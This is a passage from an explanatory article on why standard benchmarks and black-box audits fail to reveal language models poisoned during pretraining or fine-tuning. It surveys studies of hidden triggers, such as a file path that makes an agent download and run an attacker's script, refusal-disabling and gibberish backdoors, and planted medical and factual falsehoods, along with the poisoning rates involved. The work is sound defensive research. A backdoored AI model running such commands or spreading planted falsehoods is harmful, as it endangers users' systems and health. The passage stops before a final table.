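# Why standard benchmarks fail to reveal poisoned language models

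## What is a poisoned language model, and what do benchmarks measure?

A poisoned language model is one trained on data that someone planted or altered to change its behaviour. The change can be so narrow that the model acts normally until a particular word or subject comes up, so the usual tests may give it a normal score. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text that contained a small share of planted documents. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, a program that carries out plain-English requests by issuing commands on the user's computer. Given ordinary requests, the agent behaves like one trained on clean text. But when a user, doing nothing unusual, makes a request involving a file path that contains a certain company's name, the largest of these agents tends to issue a command that downloads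 a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

### Training, and the text nobody reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output, also called parameters) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Over enough text, the model learns grammar, facts and most of its general abilities. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. Developers get that much text mainly by copying the public web.

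A pretrained model only continues text, so developers post-train it, usually in several stages, to make it a useful assistant. Hu and colleagues first trained their models on example conversations and terminal sessions (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally rewarded them for solving command-line tasks whose results a program could check (reinforcement learning). The data in all three stages was clean, so the planted behaviour came from pretraining alone, and it persisted through post-training.

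Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check their post-training data by hand, but that pretraining collections are so large that verifying individual documents is "virtually impossible". Both of these experiments used 100 billion tokens, which is small by commercial standards. At three words to every four tokens, that is 75 billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year 2,500 years to finish. Developers rely on automatic filters instead, and anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text past them.

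### Poison, triggers and topics

Poison, in this setting, is the planted or altered text itself. The poisoning rate is its share of the training data:

poisoning rate = planted tokens ÷ all training tokens

Zhang and colleagues mostly used a rate of 0.1%, or one billion planted tokens for every trillion in the collection. Some researchers count documents instead of tokens, which gives a different rate when planted documents are longer or shorter than typical ones. A rate can also make an attack sound harder than it is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents can suffice whether the model has 600 million parameters or 13 billion.

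The stage at which the poison enters also matters. An attacker who can reach the post-training data has a much easier job, because those datasets are far smaller and the model trains on them last. Researchers often poison models at this stage too, because fine-tuning an existing model costs a tiny fraction as much as pretraining a new one. Their results are useful, but they are indirect evidence about poison that enters with the web text used in pretraining.

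The planted behaviour comes in two forms. The first, a triggered backdoor, appears only when the input contains a particular string, phrase or situation, called the trigger. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model that receives a fixed string after an ordinary instruction answers with gibberish. In another, the string makes the model repeat its prompt, including any private text in it. These strings are meaningless and hardly ever occur in normal writing, so the attacker has to get them in front of the model somehow, for example by putting them on a web page that an agent will read. The file path in the opening case, by contrast, is ordinary text that turns up on the victim's own machine, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver it.

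Topic-bound poison is a planted falsehood or bias that needs no trigger, so it reaches every user who raises its subject. Zhang and colleagues wrote planted conversations about 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, always favouring one side, such as one brand of printer over another or the wrong answer about which of two rivers is longer. When asked after post-training whether Texas is bigger than California, the largest poisoned model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave made-up areas for both states.

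Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, fit both forms into one scheme by treating topic-bound poison as an attack with an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker leaves the user's input unchanged. The border between the two forms is blurry, since a topic is a kind of condition and a company's name in a file path is close to being a topic. But they require different tests. Testers will find a topic-bound falsehood if they ask plain questions about the right subject, but they may never type a backdoor's trigger, however many subjects they ask about. In this respect the file path belongs with the triggered backdoors, because only a narrow and fairly arbitrary detail of the request sets off the behaviour.

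For either form, experimenters report an attack success rate, the share of triggered or on-topic prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. They must decide what counts as an appearance. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a second model finds the text, was above 100. This means roughly that the second model gave the average token a probability below 1%. For false beliefs, they checked whether the poisoned model gave a higher probability to the planted answer than to its rival.

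The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the attacker's command, reasoning that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of containing the command, this measure gives 1 − (1 − *p*)^32, so a behaviour that appears in 1% of single answers scores 27.5%. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if the experimenters counted successes the same way.

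### What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and developers report a model's average score on it. Capability benchmarks measure what a model knows or can do, and most of the well-known ones are multiple choice. MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 in each. Students collected the questions by hand from practice exams and similar sources. The prompt contains the subject's name, up to five solved examples, and the question with its four options, followed by the word "Answer". The model assigns probabilities to the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on average. The largest version of GPT-3 scored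 43.9%, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

So each question is scored right or wrong based on a single letter. The score doesn't reflect anything else the model might write, or anything it might do with access to a terminal.

HellaSwag tests common sense in the same format. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the beginnings of video captions and how-to articles and paired each with four endings, one of which is real. A language model wrote the other three, and the researchers kept those that another program could not easily distinguish from the real ending. One wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People picked the right ending 95.6% of the time, while the best model of 2019 scored 47.3%. The test set has 10,000 items, and the result is again one average.

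Safety benchmarks test a model's willingness to help with harmful requests, rather than its ability, by measuring the share of such requests it refuses. JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories of misuse, each matched with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless match asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. The harmless requests identify models that score well on safety by refusing anything that sounds suspicious. Because the answers are free text, a person or program has to judge them, so the researchers compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts. The best judge, a language model with a prompt written for the task, agreed with the experts on 90.7% of 300 examples, while one that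 only looked for set phrases agreed on 56%.

Safety testers also use the term "attack success rate", but they mean the share of harmful requests that a model answers when the tester adds a jailbreak, which is a wording designed to get round its refusals. This rate doesn't measure the effect of planted data. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that the figures are hard to compare even within the jailbreak literature, because researchers use different hazard lists, prompts, judges and scoring rules.

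The same 100 requests can test for poisoning, but only if the tester already has the trigger. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to switch off refusals, then sent the model the JailbreakBench requests with the trigger appended. Post-training had largely removed this backdoor, and the poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones. An outside tester running the published benchmark would have sent the requests without the trigger. That would have measured what Fendley and colleagues call clean performance, which is averaged over unpoisoned prompts, rather than the attack success rate, which is averaged over poisoned ones. Attackers have good reason to keep clean performance unchanged.

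### What an auditor can see

Unlike a benchmark run, an audit examines a model or its data to find hidden behaviour. How much it can find depends heavily on what the auditor can access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which lets the auditor query the system and observe its outputs, from white-box access, which adds the weights and the activations (the intermediate results of the computation). It puts data, code and documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead includes the training data in white-box access. For poison, it is useful to treat weights and data separately because they support different searches.

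| What the auditor has | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- |
| Queries only (black-box) | Running benchmarks, asking about suspect subjects, trying out guesses at a trigger |
| Weights (white-box) | All of that without limits on queries, plus reading activations and searching by computation for inputs that produce strange outputs |
| Training data | Looking for the planted documents themselves, or training further models on parts of the data |
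| A matched clean model | Giving the same prompts to both models and looking for differences |

Most outsiders are in the first row. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, found that most third-party evaluators of the leading companies' models had only black-box access, on the same public terms as ordinary users. Companies have remained reluctant to give outsiders more access even after some serious incidents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

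Some evidence suggests that the access in the lower rows of the table is worth seeking. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game, in which researchers train a model with a hidden objective and ask teams to discover it. A team with the weights and the training data found the objective, but the team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team had both, the comparison doesn't show how much the weights or the data contributed. Goyal and colleagues' own experiments concerned fairness, manipulated audit evidence and lying rather than poison. They found that more access to a model's internals brought diminishing returns, and that extra queries or computing power could sometimes make up for a lack of access.

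The strongest comparison is with a matched clean model, trained in the same way on the same data minus the poison, but almost nobody outside a laboratory experiment has one. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues could train one because they had planted the poison and knew what to leave out. A developer with a suspicious model could pay for a second pretraining run, but without knowing which documents to remove would train on the poison again. A developer who already knew which documents were poisoned would not need the comparison to find them.

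## How do models with a hidden trigger score on benchmarks?

Models with a hidden trigger score about as well as clean models. Four research groups planted triggers in pretraining data and tested the resulting models on ordinary prompts, and none found a significant loss of ability. But some groups tested much more than others. One summarized its poisoned models' benchmark scores in a single sentence, and another ran benchmarks on only one of the models it had poisoned in pretraining.

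### Gibberish on command

Zhang and colleagues ran the first of these studies in 2024. They used the public code for OLMo, a family of fully open language models, to train models in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the text used to train the original OLMo models. The planted documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. The team trained a separate set of models for each attack, so no model had more than one planted behaviour.

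To test the gibberish backdoor, the researchers gave the post-trained models everyday instructions and measured the share of answers that were gibberish. When the trigger followed the instruction, the share reached 100% in some models. Without the trigger, the researchers could not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones. Poisoning 0.01% of the training data worked about as well as their usual 0.1%, and the attack still succeeded at 0.001%, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion.

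Counting gibberish is a crude test because a poisoned model might write fluent answers that are slightly worse than a clean model's without changing the count. Benchmarks are the natural way to check for this, and Zhang and colleagues ran eight, including HellaSwag. But they published scores only for their clean models, which averaged between 47% at the smallest size and 51% at the largest. They wrote only that the poisoned models showed no significant differences. Some of these tests could not have shown much of a loss anyway. On WinoGrande, the clean models scored 50% to 55%, when guessing between the two options would score about 50%.

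Souly and colleagues tested how the amount of poison needed to plant the same kind of backdoor changes with model size. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated everything with three random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run), for 72 models in all. One hundred documents failed to plant the backdoor. With 250, the perplexity of the models' text rose by more than 200 after the trigger at every size, and a rise of 50 is already enough for noticeable damage. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

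The researchers gave these models clean prompts from a public text collection and measured the perplexity of the continuations, which stayed coherent. They ran no benchmarks on the 72 models, and all 72 were trained on poisoned data, so there was no matched clean model for comparison. The experiment is strong evidence that a gibberish backdoor needs little poison, but weak evidence that the poisoned models lost no ability.

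### Scores side by side

Souly and colleagues tested Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints. They loaded the checkpoint from 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining, trained it on five batches of entirely poisoned text, and finished with 995 clean batches. The planted behaviour was a switch from English to German after the trigger. They then ran eight benchmarks on this model and on the original.

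The largest change was on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, where the score fell from 23.0% to 22.0%. When the researchers ran the original, clean Pythia through LogiQA themselves, it scored 1.5 points higher than the published result, so repeating the test changed the score more than the poison did.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, planted a different kind of secret in smaller models, with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained the two smaller models on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion. The training data was mostly educational web text and synthetic textbooks, and less than 0.005% of it was poisoned. They compared the poisoned models with clean ones on seven benchmarks and found no significant difference in scores.

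Hu and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They trained models with the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family, from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on filtered web text with 0.1% poison. The trigger was either the file path with the company's name or a rare string of symbols. The poison either imitated chats in which the assistant issues the malicious command or stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. With three seeds for every combination, they trained 36 poisoned models and compared them with one clean model at each size.

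The table gives average scores from the three studies. The scores for Pythia and for the models of Bouaziz and colleagues are simple averages of the published results. For the Bouaziz models, they cover six of the study's seven benchmarks.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Benchmarks averaged | Clean | Poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Switch to German | 8 | 59.0% | 59.0% |
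| *Winter Soldier*, 135 million | Secret response to a secret prompt | 6 | 36.2% | 36.0% to 36.4% (three models) |
| *Winter Soldier*, 360 million | The same | 6 | 39.1% | 38.6% to 39.3% (three models) |
| *Winter Soldier*, 1.4 billion | The same | 6 | 41.5% | 41.3% to 41.9% (three models) |
| Qwen3 architecture, 4 billion | Download and run the attacker's script | 5 | 58.3% | 58.5% (mean of twelve models) |

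Each comparison has weaknesses. The small models of Bouaziz and colleagues scored between 23.9% and 25.9% on MMLU with or without poison. Guessing gives 25%, so MMLU could not have shown any harm to these models. Individual scores also varied more than the averages. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the clean 360-million-parameter model scored 23.6% and one poisoned version scored 21.2%, while at 1.4 billion parameters one poisoned version beat the clean model by 1.2 points. These differences look like noise, but it is hard to be sure with so few runs.

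The 58.5% from Hu and colleagues makes the attack look better than it is because it averages all twelve poisoned models. Half of them were trained on the imitation chats, which mostly failed to plant a working backdoor. Hu and colleagues also ran these general benchmarks right after pretraining, and used a different test for the finished agents.

A score can also drop for reasons unrelated to poison. Souly and colleagues poisoned another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, during fine-tuning instead of pretraining, using 100 poisoned examples among 1,000. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95% to 75%. When they fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples with no poison, the score fell to 50%. They attribute part of the drop to the free-form answers in the fine-tuning data, which left the models worse at replying with a single letter. Each test had 100 questions,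 so the exact figures are rough, but the clean model clearly lost more than the poisoned one.

### A secret that its owner can test for

A backdoor that Bouaziz and colleagues designed to protect datasets shows how easy detection becomes for someone who knows the trigger. A publisher who suspects that a company will train on its data plants a secret in the data, then checks the company's model for it. The secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one, five or ten random tokens. To plant it, the researchers computed text that pushes a model's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret pair would. This text contains neither the prompt nor its pairing with the response.

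The publisher then sends the secret prompt and looks at the model's most probable tokens at each position of the response. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of *V* tokens and the publisher sees the top ℓ of them. Since the publisher picked the response at random, a model that never trained on the data has a probability of

*q* = ℓ ÷ *V*

of listing the right token at any position. The vocabulary in these experiments had 49,136 tokens, so with the top 20 visible, *q* is about 1 in 2,500. The number of hits among *n* response tokens follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. For a five-token response, the probability of five hits by luck is *q*^5, or about 1 in 10^17. Using four secrets with five-token responses on the 1.4-billion model, the researchers got a result that an innocent model would produce with a probability of about 10^−55.

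This test requires only black-box access, and some commercial interfaces show the 20 most probable tokens. It is also more rigorous than most backdoor tests, because its false-alarm rate can be calculated from the random choice of the response, without a matched clean model. But it works only if the tester knows the secret. There are about 10^1,200 possible prompts of 256 tokens, so a tester has almost no chance of guessing the right one. The researchers also gave a poisoned model normal text, random characters and other random tokens, and it produced the secret response only to the secret prompt.

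Real triggers can be much shorter and less exact. In the Pythia experiment, Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Right after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German on those phrases too, though its behaviour on other prompts did not change. Further clean training quickly removed most of these responses to similar phrases. An auditor who guesses close to a trigger may therefore see a reaction in a freshly poisoned model but none in one poisoned earlier in training.

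### An agent that passes its tests

Hu and colleagues tested their finished agents on NL2SH-ALFA, a benchmark closer to the agents' actual job. It contains 300 plain-English requests, each with a correct shell command (a command typed into a terminal). The researchers compared the clean 4B agent with 4B agents poisoned through prose documents, the poisoning style that worked. The poisoned agents got the first token of the command right 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean agent, a difference of about eight requests. They got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time, against 11.9% for the clean agent. The attacker's command appeared in 0.0% of the poisoned agents' answers.

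The researchers then wrote 995 realistic requests, each with a file path that contained the company's name but did not appear in the planted documents. The 4B agents produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries (Pass@32) for 92.7% of these requests. In a single try, the rate was 50.9%. A second language model judged that 98.5% of a sample of these commands would have worked as written. The clean agents never produced the command.

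The two rates also show that some requests are much more dangerous than others. If every request had the same 50.9% chance per try, the probability of 32 misses in a row would be 0.491^32, or roughly one in eight billion, and Pass@32 would be almost exactly 100%. But about 7% of requests never produced the command. Requests vary much more with the rare string. One 4B agent issued the command in 3.96% of single tries. If that chance were the same for every request, Pass@32 would be about 73%. It was actually 20.0%, so the successes came from a small group of requests. A tester who had the right trigger but tried it in only a few sentences could easily miss this backdoor.

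The poisoned agents also sometimes issued the attacker's command without the trigger. When the researchers removed the rare string from the test requests, or replaced it with a harmless identifier, the command still appeared in up to 0.06% of answers. At that rate, 1,000 requests with 32 answers each would produce about 19 commands that download and run a stranger's script, and a tester who looked for such commands would find them. A benchmark with one answer to each of 300 requests would produce 0.18 of them on average, and it would mark any that did appear as wrong answers.

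### Larger models, stronger backdoors

The attack worked better on larger models with both triggers. The figures below are averages over three seeds for the finished agents poisoned with prose documents.

| Parameters | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
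| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. At 1.7 billion parameters, the three runs with the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-try measure, and the lowest was below the best run at 0.6 billion. At 4 billion, even the lowest run reached 87.9%, higher than any smaller model. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. They expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in commercial models, which are far larger, but no one has tested that with this attack.

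Other experiments show a weaker link with model size. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents worked about equally well at every size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. The difficulty of the behaviour may explain the difference. Any model can easily produce gibberish, but the agent must connect a detail of the request to a specific command and then issue that command in a format it learned only in post-training.

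Attackers also seem to need more poison to teach a model harder behaviours. In Hu and colleagues' additional runs, 250 planted documents produced no successful attacks at any model size, although 250 were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. With 2,500 documents (0.0005% of the data), a 4B agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests containing the rare string. That is a tiny effect from one run, but the agent never issued the command without the string.

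### When the safety score also looks normal

The scores above all measure ability. Of the four groups, only Zhang and colleagues ran a safety benchmark on models poisoned in pretraining. They used JailbreakBench to test the backdoor meant to switch off refusals, and the poisoned models looked as safe as the clean ones even with the trigger attached.

But the trigger often made the poisoned models' answers break down into rambling text. In one published example, a clean model and a poisoned model received the same request about getting a doctor to prescribe opioids illegally, with the trigger attached. The clean model's answer disclaimed expertise and referred the user to a professional, while the poisoned model's was a jumble about fake doctors' orders and an army medical officer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak, given their limited pretraining, to write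 a coherent harmful answer. They leave open whether a more capable model could.

The safety score looked normal even though the testers had the trigger, because the benchmark measures whether answers are harmful and the backdoor had made them incoherent. Someone comparing the text of the answers with a clean model's would have noticed the difference at once.

Post-training may have weakened this backdoor, and there is other evidence that it can. Souly and colleagues gave their poisoned Pythia simulated safety training on German questions answered in English, and the planted switch to German almost disappeared. That training targeted the planted behaviour directly, which developers can do only if they have some idea of what it is. When Hu and colleagues trained their agents on general safety preferences unrelated to file paths or download commands, the backdoor hardly changed.

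### Poison that does lower quality

Enough poison does make a model measurably worse on clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained OLMo-style models at a range of poisoning rates, each with a matched clean model. Their poison was meant to degrade the model in general and carried no trigger, and they used higher rates than backdoor studies do. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

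Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1

The increase roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. The exponent *a* determines how fast the damage fades as the rate falls. A simple argument gives *a* = 2. Training on clean text takes the weights to a minimum of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A little poison moves them a distance proportional to ε, and because the loss is nearly flat around a minimum, it rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved this for smooth losses. In their training runs, however, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. They suggest that the smooth argument fails because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples.

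Suppose, for illustration, that 10% poison raises perplexity by 10%. At 0.1% poison, the rise would be 0.1% if the exponent *a* were 1 and 0.001% if it were 2. Either would be very hard to distinguish from the difference between two clean training runs. Extending a fitted curve this far below the tested rates is risky, and poison written to plant a backdoor may do less general harm than poison written to degrade the model. Still, the results are consistent with the benchmark comparisons, in that a small dose may do some damage but too little for these tests to detect.

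### How far the evidence reaches

A single Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters is the largest model poisoned in pretraining whose benchmark scores have been published alongside a clean version's. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes planting triggers at a more realistic scale, in French-English models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The training data included 25,600 planted samples for each of two harmless triggers, one meant to switch the model's output to French and the other to German. But every released model was poisoned, so there is no clean version to compare.

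Godey and colleagues' basic 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.8% on HellaSwag, against 63.7% for Llama-3.2-1B and 68.3% for OLMo-2-1B, which are of similar size. They point to their choice of training text and some details of their training code as possible causes, and suspect that other models scored higher because their training data included the web pages behind many of the questions. These explanations are plausible, and nothing suggests that the planted samples lowered the score by anything like 12 points. But a loss of one or two points from poison could go unnoticed in a gap that size, and neither a reader nor an outside auditor could detect it without training the same model again on clean data.

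Hu and colleagues also trained only one clean model per size, so it is unclear from their data how much two clean models of the same size would differ. Their experiments at lower poisoning rates were single runs too, and the results were erratic. With 50,000 documents containing the rare string, the 32-try success rate was 20.8% in a 1.7B agent and 0.8% in a 4B one, although the 4B agent also had two and a half times as much training data.

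Safety testing is the largest gap in this evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran JailbreakBench on only one backdoor, with its trigger present. Hu and colleagues included safety examples in post-training but reported no refusal rates for the agents. None of the four groups measured truthfulness, although truthfulness scores have shifted in some models backdoored through fine-tuning. The evidence that poisoned models look normal is therefore good for multiple-choice tests of ability and simple shell tasks, but thin for almost everything else a developer would test before release.

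## How do models taught falsehoods on one topic score?

Models taught falsehoods on one topic usually score about as well as clean models, even on exams in the same field. This is more surprising than the results for hidden triggers, because anyone who raises the topic can encounter the falsehoods. But a medical exam has few questions on any one treatment and tests only which of the listed answers the model ranks highest, so a model can pass it and still write dangerous advice about vaccines.

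### Medical misinformation in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of pretraining text. Most of its mentions of medical concepts come from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, but a significant share come from Common Crawl, a copy of the open web. The researchers used a commercial language model to write false articles that looked like research papers and contradicted accepted medical practice. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and 50,000 of them cost less than $100. The team generated 5,000 for each targeted term. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, gives a total of 150,000, which implies 30 terms. The terms came from general medicine, medications and neurosurgery.

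Alber and colleagues first trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. The researchers also tried much smaller shares, using misinformation about vaccines, and trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. They poisoned only models they had trained themselves, although NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, has described the targets as popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

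These models had no post-training, so the researchers gave them openings to continue, such as the name of a drug followed by "risks" or "treatment". They then reviewed hundreds of the continuations, each at least 30 tokens long, by hand for content that could harm a patient.

The lowest dose that significantly raised the rate of harmful passages was 0.001%. The researchers, quoted by Tangermann, wrote that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to write. The increase is small. Even if it means 4.8 percentage points, that is about one extra harmful passage in every 21.

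At the higher doses, poisoned models also wrote more harmful content than the clean model about medical concepts the attack had not targeted, which surprised the researchers quoted in Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. This spread should make the poisoning easier to detect with a medical exam. The researchers ran seven benchmarks, five of them medical.

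| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Test items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | Answer questions from medical licensing exams | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Answer questions from medical entrance exams | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | Answer a research question with yes, no or maybe, given a paper's abstract | 500 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions | 272 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | Answer multiple-choice questions | 265 |
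| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a story passage | 5,153 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible ending | 10,042 |

The poisoned models' scores matched those of the clean ones. Language models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the researchers ran the multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders and averaged the probabilities. But the smaller models may have been too weak for any harm to show up on the medical exams, as the similarly sized *Winter Soldier* models were on MMLU.

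### Free text against multiple choice

The researchers looked for harm in free text but took the scores mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the two formats respond differently to the same change in a model. Suppose poisoning lowers the probability a model gives the correct answer from 60% to 50% and raises the probability of a false one from 20% to 30%. The multiple-choice score changes only if the order of the options does, so it stays the same because the correct answer still ranks first. Free text reflects any shift in probability, because the model picks its words partly at random according to their probabilities. It now makes the false claim in roughly 30% of its answers instead of 20%.

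A multiple-choice exam also limits the model to the answers listed. The wrong options are mistakes that the exam's writer anticipated, and the planted falsehood may not be among them. A model that has learned a made-up side effect of a vaccine cannot express it by choosing between four unrelated diagnoses. When the model writes a free passage, it can state the falsehood, and one harmful sentence among ten correct ones is enough for a reviewer to mark the passage as harmful.

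LAMBADA is an exception, since it has no options, but it consists of stories and has nothing to do with medicine.

### Three remedies that did not help

Alber and colleagues tried three common ways of making a poisoned model safer, and none significantly reduced the rate of harmful passages. They tested two on a 4-billion-parameter model with 0.001% poison. The first began every prompt with an instruction to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers. The second put the closest match from 23 million PubMed abstracts before each prompt. For the third, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison on 16,407 medical questions and answers, going through the set ten times.

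The researchers point out that their models were not instruction-tuned, meaning they had not been trained to follow requests or make good use of added context, and that results may differ for models that are. This is a serious limitation for the first two remedies, because a model that only continues text treats a warning to avoid harm as more text to continue.

The tests were also unlikely to detect a remedy that partly worked. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a poisoned model's passages are harmful and that a remedy removes all of the added harm, lowering the rate by 4.8 points. Reviewers would have to read about 775 passages from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop with the researchers' type of test (a one-tailed comparison of two proportions) at the usual 5% threshold. If the remedy removed half of the added harm, they would need more than 3,000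 from each version. A non-significant result from a few hundred passages can't show whether a remedy did nothing or helped a little. The researchers' solution was to leave the model unchanged and check its answers against a knowledge graph.

### Beliefs that survive post-training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a planted belief remains after the model is turned into a chatbot, which Alber and colleagues could not test. For each of their 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs, they had GPT-4o write 50 questions, each with two answers, one favouring each side. They used 40 questions per pair in the planted conversations and held out ten for testing. They picked the favoured products at random, and the false facts included Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest and a hippopotamus being heavier than an elephant.

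Planted text for the 100 pairs made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about one million tokens per pair on average. Alber and colleagues planted the same amount about vaccines in a collection of nearly the same size. On held-out questions after post-training, the poisoned models consistently preferred the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Their scores on eight general benchmarks stayed normal, which is unsurprising because those benchmarks were not designed to test preferences between products, such as printer brands.

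The held-out questions had new wording but covered the same pairs. The results show that the model learned the preference and not just the sentences, but they don't show whether it learned anything about other subjects, such as other mountains.

### Editing and fine-tuning finished models

Two medical studies altered models after pretraining, and measured both the planted falsehoods and the general scores in much stronger models.

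Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed a model's weights directly, without poisoned training data. Their method relies on the finding that certain layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table. A pattern of activations representing a subject, such as insulin, goes in, and a pattern carrying associated facts comes out. The researchers calculated a change to one such layer, about 1.1% of the model's weights, that gives the chosen subject a new output. The edited model might then continue a sentence about what insulin treats with "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar) instead of "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar). Because the change is tied to the input pattern for insulin, the layer responds almost as before to patterns that don't resemble it.

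Researchers edited 1,025 false biomedical facts into models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The false completions became much more probable and the correct ones less probable, even when the researchers reworded the prompts. Text the models generated about the subject also moved closer to the false statement. Perplexity on general text did not change. Poisoned training data would probably affect unrelated answers more, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same false statements disturbed those answers more than the edits did.

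In a further experiment, Han and colleagues took questions from MedQA, one of the exams that Alber and colleagues had used, and wrote 1,048 false statements related to them. Llama-3 8B, edited with these statements, gave a different answer from the original model 36.0% of the time. Some of those changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another, but the exam clearly can detect planted falsehoods when they concern its own questions. A safety benchmark also detected tampering. When the researchers used their method to weaken Llama-3's refusals, its rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench rose from 2% to 58%.

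Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned commercial and open models on 1,000 summaries of real hospital patients' notes, paired with either normal or harmful advice. They then tested the models on 200 other patients. GPT-4o fine-tuned on normal advice recommended a Covid-19 vaccine for 99.5% of them, and the poisoned version for 20.4%. The poisoned version suggested a dangerous drug combination for 60.2% of patients, compared with 0.5% for the normal version, and an MRI scan for 97.0%, compared with 45.5%. The attack used no trigger, but the proportion of poisoned data was extreme, at 100% of these models' training examples.

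The researchers also gave the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o three medical exams. Each cell shows the score after clean fine-tuning, then the score after poisoned fine-tuning.

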